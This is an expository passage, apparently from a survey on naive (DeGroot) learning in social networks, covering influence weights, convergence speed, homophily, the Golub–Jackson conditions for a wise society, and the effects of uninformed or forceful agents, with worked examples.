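A network is aperiodic if no whole number above one divides the lengths of all its loops. This network is aperiodic even though nobody in it gives any weight to her own opinion. Ruth and Sam listen to each other, which makes a loop of two steps. Ruth also listens to Tess, who listens to Sam, who listens to Ruth, which makes a loop of three. If Tess copied Ruth instead of Sam, every loop would have an even length, and their opinions could alternate forever.

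In a strongly connected network, opinions converge from every starting point if and only if the network is aperiodic, in which case they converge to a consensus. After enough rounds in an aperiodic network, each person's opinion includes some share of everybody's initial opinion. Suppose that this share is at least 5 percent and that opinions initially range from 0 to 100. Then nobody is above 95, since at least 5 percent of each opinion comes from the person who started at 0, and similarly nobody is below 5. The range has shrunk by at least a tenth, and it shrinks by at least a tenth again with each further block of rounds.

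If the network is not strongly connected, groups that listen to nobody outside the group can each reach their own consensus. If there is only one such group and it is aperiodic, everyone else eventually adopts its view, and their initial opinions have no effect on the final consensus.

### Whose opinion counts

The consensus is a weighted average of the initial opinions, s₁p₁(0) + … + sₙpₙ(0), or sp(0) for short. The share sᵢ is person i's influence weight. To find these weights, note that the group reaches the same consensus whether we start counting from the initial opinions p(0) or from the opinions one round later, Tp(0). Therefore sp(0) = sTp(0) for any initial opinions, which requires

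s = sT, or sⱼ = s₁T₁ⱼ + s₂T₂ⱼ + … + sₙTₙⱼ for each person j.

A person's influence is thus the sum of her listeners' influences, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives her opinion. Google's PageRank uses a related measure to rank web pages, with links in place of attention.

In the three-person example, Ruth's influence equals Sam's, because only Sam listens to her and he gives her all his weight. Tess's is half of Ruth's. Since the three must add up to one, the influence weights are 2/5 for Ruth, 2/5 for Sam and 1/5 for Tess. If Ruth initially thinks that a new seed yields 40 bushels per acre and the others think 30, they should settle on 34:

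| Round | Ruth | Sam | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 35 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 35 | 35 |
| 10 | 34.1 | 33.8 | 34.4 |

If their signals are independent and equally precise, each with variance σ², the consensus has variance

σ²(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²) = σ²(4/25 + 4/25 + 1/25) = 0.36σ².

The plain average of the three signals has variance σ²/3, so the group does about as well as if it had 2.8 signals instead of three. Bayesian agents in the same network would reach the plain average in two rounds. Ruth hears the other two signals in the first round and can average all three then. In the second round, Sam adopts Ruth's estimate. Tess hears Sam announce the average of Sam's and Ruth's signals, and she already knows Sam's, so she can work out Ruth's.

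The loss is larger when attention is more uneven. Suppose nine people each listen to themselves and to a tenth person, who listens to everyone, and all ten weight their sources equally. When observation is mutual and weights are equal, as here, a person's influence is proportional to the number of people she listens to, including herself. The tenth person therefore has influence 10/28, and the others have 2/28 each. The consensus is only as accurate as the average of about 5.8 signals, although the group has ten.

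### Persuasion bias

DeMarzo and colleagues gave a reason why people might average. Suppose that the noise in people's signals is normally distributed, and that they have no other information. In the first round, a person's Bayesian estimate is then an average of the signals she hears, including her own, with weights proportional to their precisions. A signal's precision is one divided by its variance. If Ruth thinks Sam's signal is twice as precise as hers, she should give his a weight of 2/3 and her own 1/3. People can misjudge one another's precision and so choose the wrong weights, but a weighted average is still the right form of rule.

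It is also sensible to keep listening after the first round, because neighbours have now heard from people whom the listener can't observe. The mistake is to keep using the same weights. Suppose that Sam hears both Ruth and Tess, they hear only him, and all three include their own signals in their averages. After one round, Sam holds the average of all three signals, and Ruth holds the average of hers and Sam's. A Bayesian Ruth would now adopt Sam's estimate. The naive Ruth still gives equal weight to his estimate and her own, so in her new estimate her own signal and Sam's have weights of 5/12 each, and Tess's has only 2/12. Sam's signal ends up with a weight of 3/7 in the consensus, although it is no more accurate than the others. DeMarzo and colleagues use "social influence" to mean a person's effect on group opinion, which depends on how well connected she is as well as on how accurate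 she is.

A finite group pools its information optimally only if each person's influence weight is proportional to the precision of her signal. If τᵢ is the precision of person i's signal, putting these weights into s = sT gives the condition

τ₁T₁ⱼ + τ₂T₂ⱼ + … + τₙTₙⱼ = τⱼ for each person j.

When all signals are equally precise, this means the weights each person receives, including the one she gives herself, must add up to one. In the example with influence weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, Sam receives 1.5 and Tess 0.5. Ruth receives exactly one, but she still has too much influence because all of that weight comes from Sam, who has too much influence himself.

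Golub and Jackson call this condition a "knife-edge restriction". If everyone weights their neighbours equally and observation is mutual, for example, all people must have the same number of neighbours, so one additional friendship breaks the condition. A large society can learn the truth without satisfying it.

### How long agreement takes

Some patterns of disagreement keep their shape when people average, but shrink by a constant factor each round. Such a pattern is an eigenvector of T, and the factor is its eigenvalue. Agreement has eigenvalue 1, because averaging leaves it unchanged. In a strongly connected, aperiodic network, all other eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude. The longest-lasting disagreement has the second-largest eigenvalue in magnitude, λ₂, and the time needed to get close to consensus is roughly proportional to 1/log(1/|λ₂|).

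In the three-person example, |λ₂| is about 0.71. λ₂ is complex, so opinions overshoot the consensus as they converge. Ruth starts 6 bushels above the consensus of 34, and the others start 4 below it. Four rounds later, she is 1.5 below and they are 1 above.

A larger population makes it easier to see what determines λ₂. Suppose there are two villages of equal size, where everyone gives 90 percent of her weight to her own village and 10 percent to the other, spread evenly within each. After one round, everyone within a village agrees. The gap between the villages shrinks by a factor of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 each round, so it takes 21 rounds to fall to 1 percent of its initial size. If people give their own village 99 percent instead, the factor is 0.98, and it takes 228 rounds.

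The tendency to associate with people like oneself is called homophily. Golub and Jackson (2011), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, study its effect in large random networks, where the probability of a link between two people depends on which groups they belong to. With m groups of equal size, a link probability of pₛ within groups and p_d between them, and an average link probability of p, they measure homophily by

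h = (pₛ − p_d) / (mp).

This is 0 if people ignore group membership and 1 if they link only within their own group. It equals the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records what share of each group's links goes to each group. With two groups, h is the share of links within a person's own group minus the share to the other, so the two villages correspond to h = 0.8 and h = 0.98. Golub and Jackson prove that the number of rounds to consensus in a population of n people is approximately

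log n / log(1/h).

For large n, the true number of rounds is almost certainly within a factor of two of the formula's estimate. The count starts from the opinions that take longest to converge and uses a tolerance that shrinks as the population grows, so even a single person's opinion has to spread through the whole network before the result counts as a consensus. In a population of 10,000, the formula gives about 41 rounds for h = 0.8 and 456 for h = 0.98.

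The formula does not include the number of friends people have. Once the network is dense enough to be connected, doubling everyone's links makes almost no difference, because people still give the same share of their attention to each group. By contrast, one infected contact is enough to pass on a virus, so a virus spreads faster in a denser network and homophily has little effect on it.

Golub and Jackson's motivating example is a pair of polls on whether Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. In October 2004, 47 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats believed it had. Sixteen months later, the figures were 41 and 7 percent. Golub and Jackson argue that Bayesian models fit such disputes poorly because they tend to predict fast agreement. Slow averaging between two groups whose members listen mostly to each other would produce this pattern, but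 so would other things, such as a wish to defend one's party. Golub and Jackson acknowledge that policy preferences might play some role.

Slow convergence can also cause a group to make a worse decision after a short discussion than it would have made without one. Golub and Jackson describe a society in which a minority happens to hold most of the evidence for the better policy. For instance, suppose that 36 of 40 people in the minority have signals for the better policy, but only 24 of 60 in the majority do. If they vote before talking, the better policy wins by 60 votes to 40. Suppose instead that they average first, starting from 1 if their signal favours the better policy and 0 otherwise. People in the majority give 10 percent of their weight to the minority, and people in the minority give 15 percent to the majority, again spread evenly within each group. After one round, everyone in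 the majority holds an opinion of 0.45, and all 60 vote for the worse policy. They still do after two rounds, when their opinion is about 0.49. After the third round it reaches 0.52, and from then on the vote is unanimous for the better policy.

The theory also helps predict how fast opinions would converge under averaging on real networks. Golub and Jackson (2020) report that a random network model with groups defined only by age, sex and race accounts for more than half of the variation in convergence times. For networks that don't come from such a model, *Network Structure and the Speed of Learning* (Golub and Jackson, 2011) uses a related measure, degree-weighted homophily, to give a lower bound on convergence time.

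### Disagreement along one line

The same mathematics led DeMarzo and colleagues to a prediction about politics. People have opinions on many issues, and at first their disagreements on one issue may have nothing to do with those on another. If they use the same weights for every issue, and one pattern of disagreement outlasts all the others, then after many rounds person i's opinion on issue k is approximately

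cₖ + λ₂ᵗ aₖ vᵢ.

Here cₖ is the eventual consensus on issue k, and aₖ reflects how strongly people's initial opinions on that issue followed the lasting pattern. Person i's position in that pattern, vᵢ, is the same for every issue, so everyone can be placed on a single line, which DeMarzo and colleagues interpret as a left-right spectrum. Someone's view on one issue therefore helps predict her views on all the others.

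After a single round in the two villages, the only disagreement left on each issue is between one village and the other, whatever people initially thought about seeds, vaccines or taxes. This division need not have any logical connection to the issues, since it reflects who listens to whom. The disagreement also keeps shrinking, so the prediction applies to the period before consensus, which is long when λ₂ is close to 1.

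Bayesian agents would not behave this way, because they would adjust their weights as they learned where opinions came from. Naive agents' opinions may not end up on one line either, if two patterns of disagreement last equally long. With three equally separated villages, it takes two numbers to describe the remaining disagreement, because the third village's opinions can be anywhere relative to those of the other two.

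### Adjusting self-confidence

If everyone in a network starts giving 99 percent of her weight to her own current opinion and divides the rest as before, the consensus stays the same but takes far longer to reach. But if only one person becomes more self-confident, her influence rises, because she listens less to others while they listen to her as much as before.

Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation*, ask whether people could use this to make averaging more accurate. In their model, person i gives a weight of zᵢ to her own current opinion and divides the remaining 1 − zᵢ among her neighbours in fixed proportions. Let πᵢ be her influence weight if everyone's z is zero. Her actual influence is then proportional to πᵢ/(1 − zᵢ). If σᵢ² is the variance of her signal, the consensus is as accurate as Bayesian pooling exactly when

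zᵢ = 1 − απᵢσᵢ²

for everyone, where α is any positive number small enough that no z is negative. People who are central or have poor information should therefore be less self-confident. In the three-person example with equally precise signals, the group can achieve this if Tess gives half her weight to her own opinion and Ruth and Sam give none to theirs. Each person then has influence 1/3, and the variance falls from 0.36σ² to σ²/3.

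People end up with such values of z even if each is only trying to make their own final estimate as accurate as possible. As long as everyone listens to others at least a little, they all reach the same consensus, so an adjustment that helps one person helps everyone. Como and colleagues let randomly chosen people take turns setting their self-confidence to the value that is best given everyone else's. They prove that, from any starting point, the group converges with probability one to the values that pool its information optimally. There can be other equilibria, in which several equally accurate people refuse to listen to anyone. If one of them alone starts listening, she neither gains nor loses, because she only swaps her own estimate for an equally accurate one. The random adjustments therefore eventually move the group out of these equilibria.

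Como and colleagues also simulate a group of four. Its most central member has the least accurate signal, and she would have 31 percent of the influence if nobody gave extra weight to their own opinion. At the optimum she has 19 percent, and the person with the most accurate signal has 32 percent instead of 26. The variance of the consensus falls by about 9 percent. The most self-confident person at the optimum has the second-least accurate signal, but she is so peripheral that she would otherwise have too little influence.

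People may also correct the network by choosing what to learn about. In *Endogenous Network Structures with Precision and Dimension Choices* (2025), people give more weight to those who study similar things. Even without a planner to coordinate them, their choices minimise the sum of squared influence weights, which determines the variance of the consensus when signals are equally precise.

Como and colleagues' agents need to know a great deal, however, because the best level of self-confidence for one person depends on the centrality, accuracy and self-confidence of everyone else, including people she never observes. This is much of the information that a Bayesian agent needs. The agents also care only about their final estimate and not about how long it takes to reach, so a very small α is as good for them as a large one, even though it makes everyone so self-confident that opinions hardly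 move between rounds. In one simulation, all four people end up giving more than 90 percent of their weight to their own opinions.

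## When does averaging lead a large society to the truth?

Averaging rarely gives every signal the right weight, but a large society may still learn the truth. Golub and Jackson's *Naïve Learning in Social Networks* shows how wrong the weights can be before this fails.

In Golub and Jackson's model, the state μ and each person's signal are numbers between 0 and 1. Signals are independent and unbiased, so each equals μ on average, and each has a variance of at least σ² > 0. They can differ in precision and distribution. Golub and Jackson consider only networks in which opinions settle. As before, a society is wise if everyone's long-run opinion converges to the truth as the network grows.

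### The largest influence weight

The main result is that a society is wise if and only if the largest influence weight tends to zero as the population grows.

To see why, take a strongly connected network, where everyone reaches the consensus s₁p₁(0) + … + sₙpₙ(0). This consensus is unbiased, since the signals are unbiased and the weights add up to one, so only its variance matters. Number people in order of influence, so that s₁ is the largest weight. A signal between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, and therefore

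variance of the consensus ≤ (s₁² + … + sₙ²)/4 ≤ s₁(s₁ + … + sₙ)/4 = s₁/4.

By Chebyshev's inequality, the consensus misses the truth by more than ε with probability at most s₁/(4ε²), which tends to zero if s₁ does. If nobody has more than 0.1 percent of the influence (s₁ ≤ 0.001), the consensus is off by more than 0.05 with probability at most 10 percent.

Conversely, the variance of the consensus is at least s₁²σ², because the most influential person's error is independent of everyone else's. If s₁ does not tend to zero, this bound stays above some positive number in arbitrarily large networks, so the consensus can't converge to the truth. This is the only step that needs a minimum variance for individual errors, since a person who knew the truth exactly could have all the influence without making the consensus wrong.

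Since the proof uses nothing else about the signals, a society is wise either for all signals that meet the assumptions or for none. If a network is not strongly connected, the same argument applies to each group that listens to nobody outside it. A society is therefore not wise if ten of its members listen only to one another, however many other people there are.

A wise society may still need an enormous population to get close to the truth. Bullo, Fagnani and Franci (2019), in *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect*, describe a hierarchy in which everyone above the bottom level has two subordinates, and everyone below the top listens only to her superior. If the person at the top gives half her weight to herself and half to the people at the bottom, her influence in a hierarchy of L levels is 2/(L + 1). This tends to zero as L grows, and nobody else has more influence,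 so the society is wise. But a hierarchy of 30 levels has over a billion people, and she still has 6.5 percent of the influence. If all signals are equally precise, the consensus is only as accurate as the average of about 190 of them.

### Counting links

When observation is mutual and weights are equal, influence is proportional to the number of people someone listens to, dᵢ, so a society is wise if and only if

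maxᵢ dᵢ / (d₁ + … + dₙ) → 0.

Here, a large society fails to be wise only if one person keeps a lasting share of all links as the society grows. A society where nobody has more than a thousand neighbours is therefore wise, and so are some societies in which the most popular people keep gaining links. In the Barabási–Albert model, newcomers link to existing members with probability proportional to the number of links each already has. Bullo and colleagues show that this produces a wise society, but that the society is not wise if the probability rises more than proportionally with the number of links.

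The simplest failure is a star, like the earlier group of ten in which nine people listened only to themselves and a tenth, who listened to everyone. In a star of n people, this central person, the hub, listens to n people and the others to two each, so her influence is

n / (n + 2(n − 1)) = n/(3n − 2),

which tends to 1/3. If all signals have variance σ², the variance of the consensus tends to σ²/9, since everyone else's errors average out and the hub's does not. However many people join, the group never does better than nine people who pool their signals perfectly.

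| People | Hub's influence | Signals the consensus is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.7% | 5.8 |
| 100 | 33.6% | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 33.4% | 9.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 33.3% | 9.0 |

If Bayesian agents know that the network is a star, they pool all n signals in two rounds. In the first round, the hub hears every signal and averages them. In the second, everyone else adopts her estimate, which has variance σ²/n.

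The naive hub also holds the average of all signals after the first round, so in a large population she is almost exactly right. But in that same round everyone else has moved halfway towards her original signal, so when she averages their opinions in the second round, that signal makes up about half of her new opinion. Its share then falls to 1/4, rises to 3/8 and eventually settles at 1/3. If her signal was 0.6 and the truth is 0.3, her opinion goes from 0.6 to 0.3, back up to 0.45, and eventually settles at 0.4, as does everyone else's.

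Leaders reduce the accuracy of the consensus much less when there are many of them. Suppose a million people live in 1,000 villages, each a star whose hub also exchanges opinions with ten other hubs, so that the whole network is connected. Together the hubs still have about a third of the influence, but each has only 0.03 percent. The consensus is as accurate as an average of about 8,800 signals instead of nine.

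### Prominent groups

In other networks, people may divide their attention unequally or listen to someone who doesn't listen to them. Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if, after some number of rounds t, everyone outside it gives it at least a share α of their weight, directly or through others. If groups of bounded size are prominent in every network, with the same α > 0 throughout, the society is not wise.

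The proof takes only a few lines. Let s_B be the group's total influence. Influence weights are the same whether we count rounds one at a time or in blocks of t, and over a block of t rounds the people outside give the group at least a share α of their weight. Hence

s_B ≥ α(1 − s_B), and so s_B ≥ α/(1 + α).

If five columnists together get 5 percent of everyone's attention, they have at least 4.8 percent of the influence, and one of them has at least 0.95 percent. This is true in a country of any size, so the consensus will reflect that columnist's error even in a very large one. A widely consulted source can also distort the consensus without having a signal of its own. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an AI system trained on people's opinions feeds a weighted average back to them, which changes how much each person's signal counts.

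The converse also holds. If influence does not vanish, there are arbitrarily large networks in which someone keeps, say, 5 percent of the influence. After enough rounds, almost 5 percent of everyone's opinion comes from her, so she is a prominent group by herself. However, finding her can require following opinions through very many rounds. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, therefore considers the condition useful mainly for quickly ruling out wisdom, and notes that nobody has found conditions that are both exact and easy to interpret.

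People's influence also depends on how much they listen. Suppose every follower gives a share a of her weight to one leader and the rest to herself, while the leader gives a share δ to the followers, spread evenly, and the rest to herself. The leader's influence is then

a/(a + δ).

Suppose each follower puts a share *a* of their weight on a leader's opinion, and she puts a total share δ of hers on theirs. If both shares are 1 percent, she has half of all influence, although her followers almost ignore her. If δ were 99 percent, her influence would be only 1 percent. Even if *a* tends to zero as the population grows, her influence persists as long as δ shrinks at least as fast.

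### A line of people

A society can also fail without anyone receiving much more attention than she gives. Suppose n people stand in a line. Each gives a share 1 − δ of her weight to the person on her left and δ to the person on her right, where δ is less than 1/2. The two people at the ends give themselves the weight that would have gone to a missing neighbour. Putting these weights into s = sT shows that each person has δ/(1 − δ) times the influence of the person on her left. With r = δ/(1 − δ), and since the weights must add up to one,

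sᵢ = rⁱ⁻¹ (1 − r)/(1 − rⁿ).

(The 2009 preprint of Golub and Jackson's paper has n + 1 as the last exponent, but then the weights don't add up to one.)

If δ = 1/3, then r = 1/2, and in a long line the first person has half of the influence, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. The consensus is then about as accurate as the average of three signals, however long the line is. If δ = 1/10, the first person alone has 8/9 of the influence.

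Attention in this network is almost equal. Everyone except the two people at the ends receives a total weight of exactly one, as optimal pooling of equally precise signals requires. With δ = 1/3, the first person receives 4/3 and the last 2/3. These small deviations matter because everyone after the first listens mostly to the person before them, so the first person's signal eventually dominates opinions even at the far end.

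However, this takes a long time. With δ = 1/3, information moves left to right by about a third of a place per round on average, so in a line of a million people the first person's signal takes around three million rounds to dominate at the other end. Bullo and colleagues therefore reverse the order of the limits. They fix the number of rounds, let the population grow, and ask whether the average opinion stays accurate. It does on the line, because after k rounds nobody's signal can make up more than 2ᵏ/n of the average opinion.

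The opposite can also happen. In another of their examples, n − 1 followers listen only to a hub. The hub listens to all of them and to one member of a club of n people, who all listen to one another. After one round, all the followers have adopted the hub's signal, so that signal makes up about half of the average opinion. But the hub's long-run influence is only 1/(n + 1), because nearly all the links are inside the club. This society is wise, but a poll taken after one round could be far off. For a large population that talks only briefly, the result for a fixed number of rounds may be more relevant.

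### Balance and dispersion

Golub and Jackson give two conditions that together guarantee wisdom. Both conditions concern only the weights people give one another directly, so they can be checked without following opinions over many rounds. T(B, C) is the total weight that members of group B give to members of group C.

- **Balance:** For small groups B, the ratio T(everyone else, B)/T(B, everyone else) stays below some fixed bound as the population grows. "Small" means up to a size limit that may grow as slowly as we like, but must eventually exceed any given number.
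- **Minimal out-dispersion:** There are numbers q and r > 0 such that any group of fixed size with at least q members gives a total weight of at least r to any set of people that includes almost everyone, once the population is large enough.

The star violates balance because the hub receives a total weight of (n − 1)/2 from the others and gives them less than one. The line satisfies balance. With δ = 1/3, for example, the first ten people receive 2/3 from the rest and give them 1/3. But the line violates out-dispersion, because the first ten people listen to nobody beyond the eleventh and so give no weight to a set that includes almost everyone.

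To see why the two conditions suffice together, divide the population into a group H of the k most influential people and the rest, L. Adding up the equations s = sT for the members of H, and cancelling the weight they give one another, gives

Σ (over i in H) sᵢ × (weight i gives to L) = Σ (over i in L) sᵢ × (weight i gives to H).

Everyone in H has influence of at least s_k, and everyone in L has at most s_{k+1}. Therefore

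s_k / s_{k+1} ≤ T(L, H)/T(H, L).

Suppose exactly k people keep some influence as the population grows, while everyone else's influence vanishes. The left side then grows without limit, but balance keeps the right side bounded, which is a contradiction.

On the line, influence falls by half from each person to the next, so no fixed number of people hold all the lasting influence, and this argument doesn't apply. Out-dispersion covers such cases. Let k now grow with the population, slowly enough for balance to apply, and choose it so that k × s_k tends to zero. This is possible because if sᵢ were at least x/i over an ever longer range of people, for some fixed x > 0, the influence weights would add up to more than one. By out-dispersion, the q most influential people give L a total weight of at least r, so the left side of the equation is at least r × s_q. The right side is at most s_k × T(L,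 H). By balance, this is at most a constant times s_k × T(H, L), and T(H, L) is at most k because each of the k people in H gives a total weight of one. So the right side tends to zero, and s_q does too. Fewer than q people can then keep any influence, and by the first argument, nobody does.

Balance is also sufficient if the attention that small groups receive comes from a broad part of society. Golub and Jackson admit that their conditions can be hard to check in particular networks. The conditions are also not necessary. The hierarchy described by Bullo and colleagues is wise even though the q people at the top give almost all of their outgoing weight to the lowest level and every other small group can have a very narrow focus.

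### Fast agreement and accurate agreement

A society's speed of agreement reveals nothing about whether it is wise. Golub and Jackson show this with four cases, given here with a self-weight of 99 percent in the slow ones:

| | Fast agreement | Slow agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Wise** | Everyone weights all people equally | Everyone gives herself 99% and spreads the rest equally |
| **Not wise** | Everyone gives all her weight to one person | Everyone gives herself 99% and the rest to one person |

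In the fast cases, everyone agrees after one round. In the slow ones, differences shrink by 1 percent per round, so it takes 459 rounds to reduce them to a hundredth of their initial size. This speed depends on λ₂, the fraction of the longest-lasting disagreement that remains after each round. Accuracy depends on how evenly influence is distributed. Two villages that mostly ignore each other can disagree for hundreds of rounds and still end up with a nearly perfect estimate, because everyone has equal influence.

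### What Bayesian agents need

These obstacles would not stop the Bayesian agents of DeMarzo and colleagues, who know the network and announce their estimates. They pool all n signals within n² rounds. Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators*, prove that such agents need at most 2nD rounds if observation is mutual and signals are equally precise, where D is the greatest distance between any two people, counted in steps along the network. If the network is a tree, meaning it has no loops of three or more people, they need only D rounds. No method could be faster, because the most distant signals take D rounds to arrive.

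The line is a tree, so Bayesian agents on it combine all the signals within n − 1 rounds. In a line of five, the person in the middle hears two estimates after the first round, one averaging the first three signals and the other the last three. She multiplies each estimate by three, adds the results, subtracts her own signal because both include it, and divides by five. Averagers who give more weight to one side, with δ = 1/3, reach an estimate only as accurate as the average of three signals, even if the line has a million people.

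For Bayesian agents who act only once, the corresponding obstacle is an excessively influential group, on which infinitely many people may depend for everything they learn from others. A prominent group needs only some of everyone's attention, so naive agents are easier to mislead, as Golub and Jackson point out. The comparison is loose, however, because the Bayesian agents see actions instead of estimates and usually need unbounded signals to learn.

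### Biased or related signals

The theorem relies heavily on the signals being unbiased and independent. Suppose farmers all test a new seed in an unusually wet year, and everyone's estimate is too high by 0.1 on average. Since influence weights add to one, the consensus will also be too high by 0.1 on average in any network, and a larger population only makes the error more consistently close to 0.1. Bayesian agents could subtract the bias if they knew about it, but they would make the same mistake if they believed the signals were unbiased.

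Signals can also be unbiased but correlated, for instance if farmers don't know whether the year was unusually good or bad for the seed. Some correlation is harmless. If each signal is correlated only with those of a few neighbours, the variance of the consensus still tends to zero when the largest influence weight does. But if all signals have variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ > 0, the variance is

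σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)(s₁² + … + sₙ²)],

which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.1, a wise society of any size does no better than ten independent signals. A large star does as well as five, so the wise society's unlimited advantage shrinks to a factor of two. Bayesian agents can't do better than ten either, because the plain average is already the best estimate.

With other patterns of correlation, they can do much better. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (Razaq and Altafini, 2025) gives an example that amounts to three people, where the third person's error is the sum of the other two people's errors. Adding the first two estimates and subtracting the third gives the exact truth. The DeGroot rule can't do this because its weights are never negative. The first two errors have variances of 1 and 2, and the most accurate consensus that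 averaging can reach has a variance of 0.875.

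## What can stop averaging from working in a balanced network?

Golub and Jackson proved that averaging leads a large society to the truth if each person's influence shrinks toward zero as the society grows. The theorem assumes that everyone starts with a signal and follows the rule exactly, and that people hear only from one another. If any of these assumptions is false, averaging can fail badly, even in a network where nobody gets much more attention than anyone else.

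### People who start without an opinion

When a new seed reaches a region, most farmers have never heard of it. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2019) adapts the DeGroot rule to such cases. Neighbours observe each other, and each person takes the plain average of her own and her neighbours' opinions, ignoring anyone who has no opinion yet. Someone without an opinion therefore adopts whatever reaches her first.

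Suppose seven farmers live along a road and talk only to their next-door neighbours. The first and third have tried the seed and estimate its yield at 40 and 30 bushels per acre. The others know nothing about it.

| Round | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | – | 30 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 30 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 37.5 | 35 | 31.7 | 30 | 30 | – | – |
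| 4 | 35.5 | 34.4 | 32.5 | 30.9 | 30.2 | 30 | 30 |
| Eventually | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |

Bayesian agents who knew the network and had tried the seed would settle on 35. Here, four farmers first hear about the seed from the third farmer's side of the road, and their copies of her estimate then count as separate opinions.

In general, the network splits into territories, each made up of the people who are closer to one informed person than to any other. Banerjee and colleagues show that an informed person's influence weight is approximately

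(links held by people in her territory) / (links held by everyone),

where each person also counts as linked to herself. On the road, the farmers at the two ends have two links each and the others three, which makes 19. The third farmer's territory contains herself and the four farmers beyond her, with 14 links. The first farmer's contains only herself, with two. The second farmer is equally far from both, so the formula gives only bounds: the third farmer's weight is between 14/19 and 17/19. In this case the second farmer's links split evenly, and the exact weight is 15.5/19, or 82 percent. If the two estimates are equally precise, the consensus is worth only 1.4 signals instead of two.

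The formula works because a person's first opinion counts in proportion to her number of links, as in the DeGroot rule with equal weights, and that opinion usually comes from the nearest informed person. It can be a mixture only near the borders between territories.

If only a few people start with signals, almost all their information can be lost, even in a network that would be wise if everyone had a signal. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, a large ring of people surrounds a branching tree, and nobody has more than three neighbours. If the tree has 20 levels, the ring has over ten billion people, and about three million links connect it to the tree, roughly 3,300 places apart. Suppose five random people on the ring have signals. The one closest to a link gets her opinion into the tree first, on average nearly 300 rounds before the next. Her opinion then takes only about 40 rounds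 to cross the tree and reach the ring at all the other links. Nearly everybody on the ring hears from her first, so the consensus is hardly better than one person's signal.

In the tree, one person has a huge head start. In networks that resemble a grid, the territories around randomly chosen people are usually of similar size. Banerjee and colleagues prove for these networks that, with k informed people, the expected variance of the consensus is at most Cσ²/k, where C depends on neither k nor the population size. Adding random long-distance links doesn't change this result, because the links help everyone's opinion spread.

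*Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations of the process on advice networks from 75 Indian villages, with between 2 and 30 randomly chosen households receiving signals. The average information loss was 22.4 percent, so ten signals were about as informative as eight. The loss was 34.4 percent when the informed households were clustered together.

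Clustering informed people is harmful because those in the middle of a cluster have nobody left to inform. On a large ring with a few small, equally spaced clusters, only the two outermost people in each cluster affect the consensus. In one example with 300 people, three of the eight informed people have a signal of 1 and the other five have 0. Their signals average 0.375, but the group settles on 0.97 because the two clusters are close together and the people at the outer ends both have a 1. An organisation that wants people to learn about a new crop should therefore spread out its demonstration plots.

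Even when the consensus is close to the average signal, people can't tell whether it is based on three signals or thirty. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people could pass on the names of those who had signals, and possibly the signals themselves. That would let everyone compute the average directly, but remembering many names becomes a burden.

### People who do not listen

Suppose that everyone has a signal, but one person, Ruth, never changes her opinion. If everyone else listens to her directly or through others, they all end up agreeing with her, however little attention she gets. This follows from the equation for influence weights, s = sT. Ruth gives herself all her weight, so her equation is

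s_Ruth = s_Ruth + Σ (over everyone else) sᵢ × (weight i gives to Ruth).

The sum must be zero, so anyone else who listens to Ruth has no influence. By the same argument, the people who listen to them have none either, and so on through the network, which leaves Ruth with all the influence.

One person who stops listening to others can unbalance a network that was perfectly balanced before. She gives no weight to anybody else, so the ratio in Golub and Jackson's balance condition, which divides the weight she gets from others by the weight she gives them, becomes infinite. She may need a long time to win people over, though. If a million people each give her 0.1 percent of their attention and spread the rest evenly among themselves, the gap between their average opinion and hers shrinks by 0.1 percent per round and takes 693 rounds to halve. If two people disagree and never change their minds,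 the network never reaches consensus, and everyone else ends up somewhere between them.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2009), in *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, study people who rarely listen, which is probably more realistic. In their model, people meet in random pairs. Usually both adopt the average of their two opinions, which keeps the total of all opinions constant, so without further complications the society reaches the exact average of its initial opinions. But some people are forceful. When a forceful person j influences i, her own opinion stays the same and his becomes

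εxᵢ + (1 − ε)xⱼ, with 0 < ε ≤ 1/2.

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that even forceful people are sometimes influenced by others. Everyone then reaches a consensus, but its value is random because it depends on who happens to meet whom and when.

A simple case shows how much difference occasional listening makes. Suppose that one person in a population of n is forceful, and that people always move halfway towards her opinion when they meet her (ε = 1/2), while she moves halfway towards theirs in only a fraction q of meetings. On average, her influence weight is then 1/q times anyone else's, which gives her a share of

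1 / (1 + q(n − 1)).

If one person listens in only 1 percent of meetings, she has 9 percent of the influence in a population of 1,000 but only 0.01 percent in a population of a million. If she never listens (q = 0), she has all the influence in both, so a larger population reduces her influence only if she listens at least occasionally.

The people an influential person listens to can also become influential. Suppose a newspaper editor belongs to a circle of ten people who average normally with one another. The circle's only link to the other 990 people is between the editor and one outsider, whom she listens to in 1 percent of their meetings. Each of the ten then has 100 times the influence of each outsider, and together they have about half of the total. The other nine are as influential as the editor, even if they have never met her. Acemoglu and colleagues call this result surprising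 and explain that opinions mix quickly within the circle, so the editor passes on the circle's average opinion.

Forceful people do the most damage in divided societies, where they hear mainly from people they have already influenced. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that misinformation disappears in large, well-connected networks if only a few people are forceful and none of them directly influences too much of the population. They also note that Bayesian listeners would limit the damage by giving little weight to anyone likely to be misleading them.

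### Small mistakes that add up

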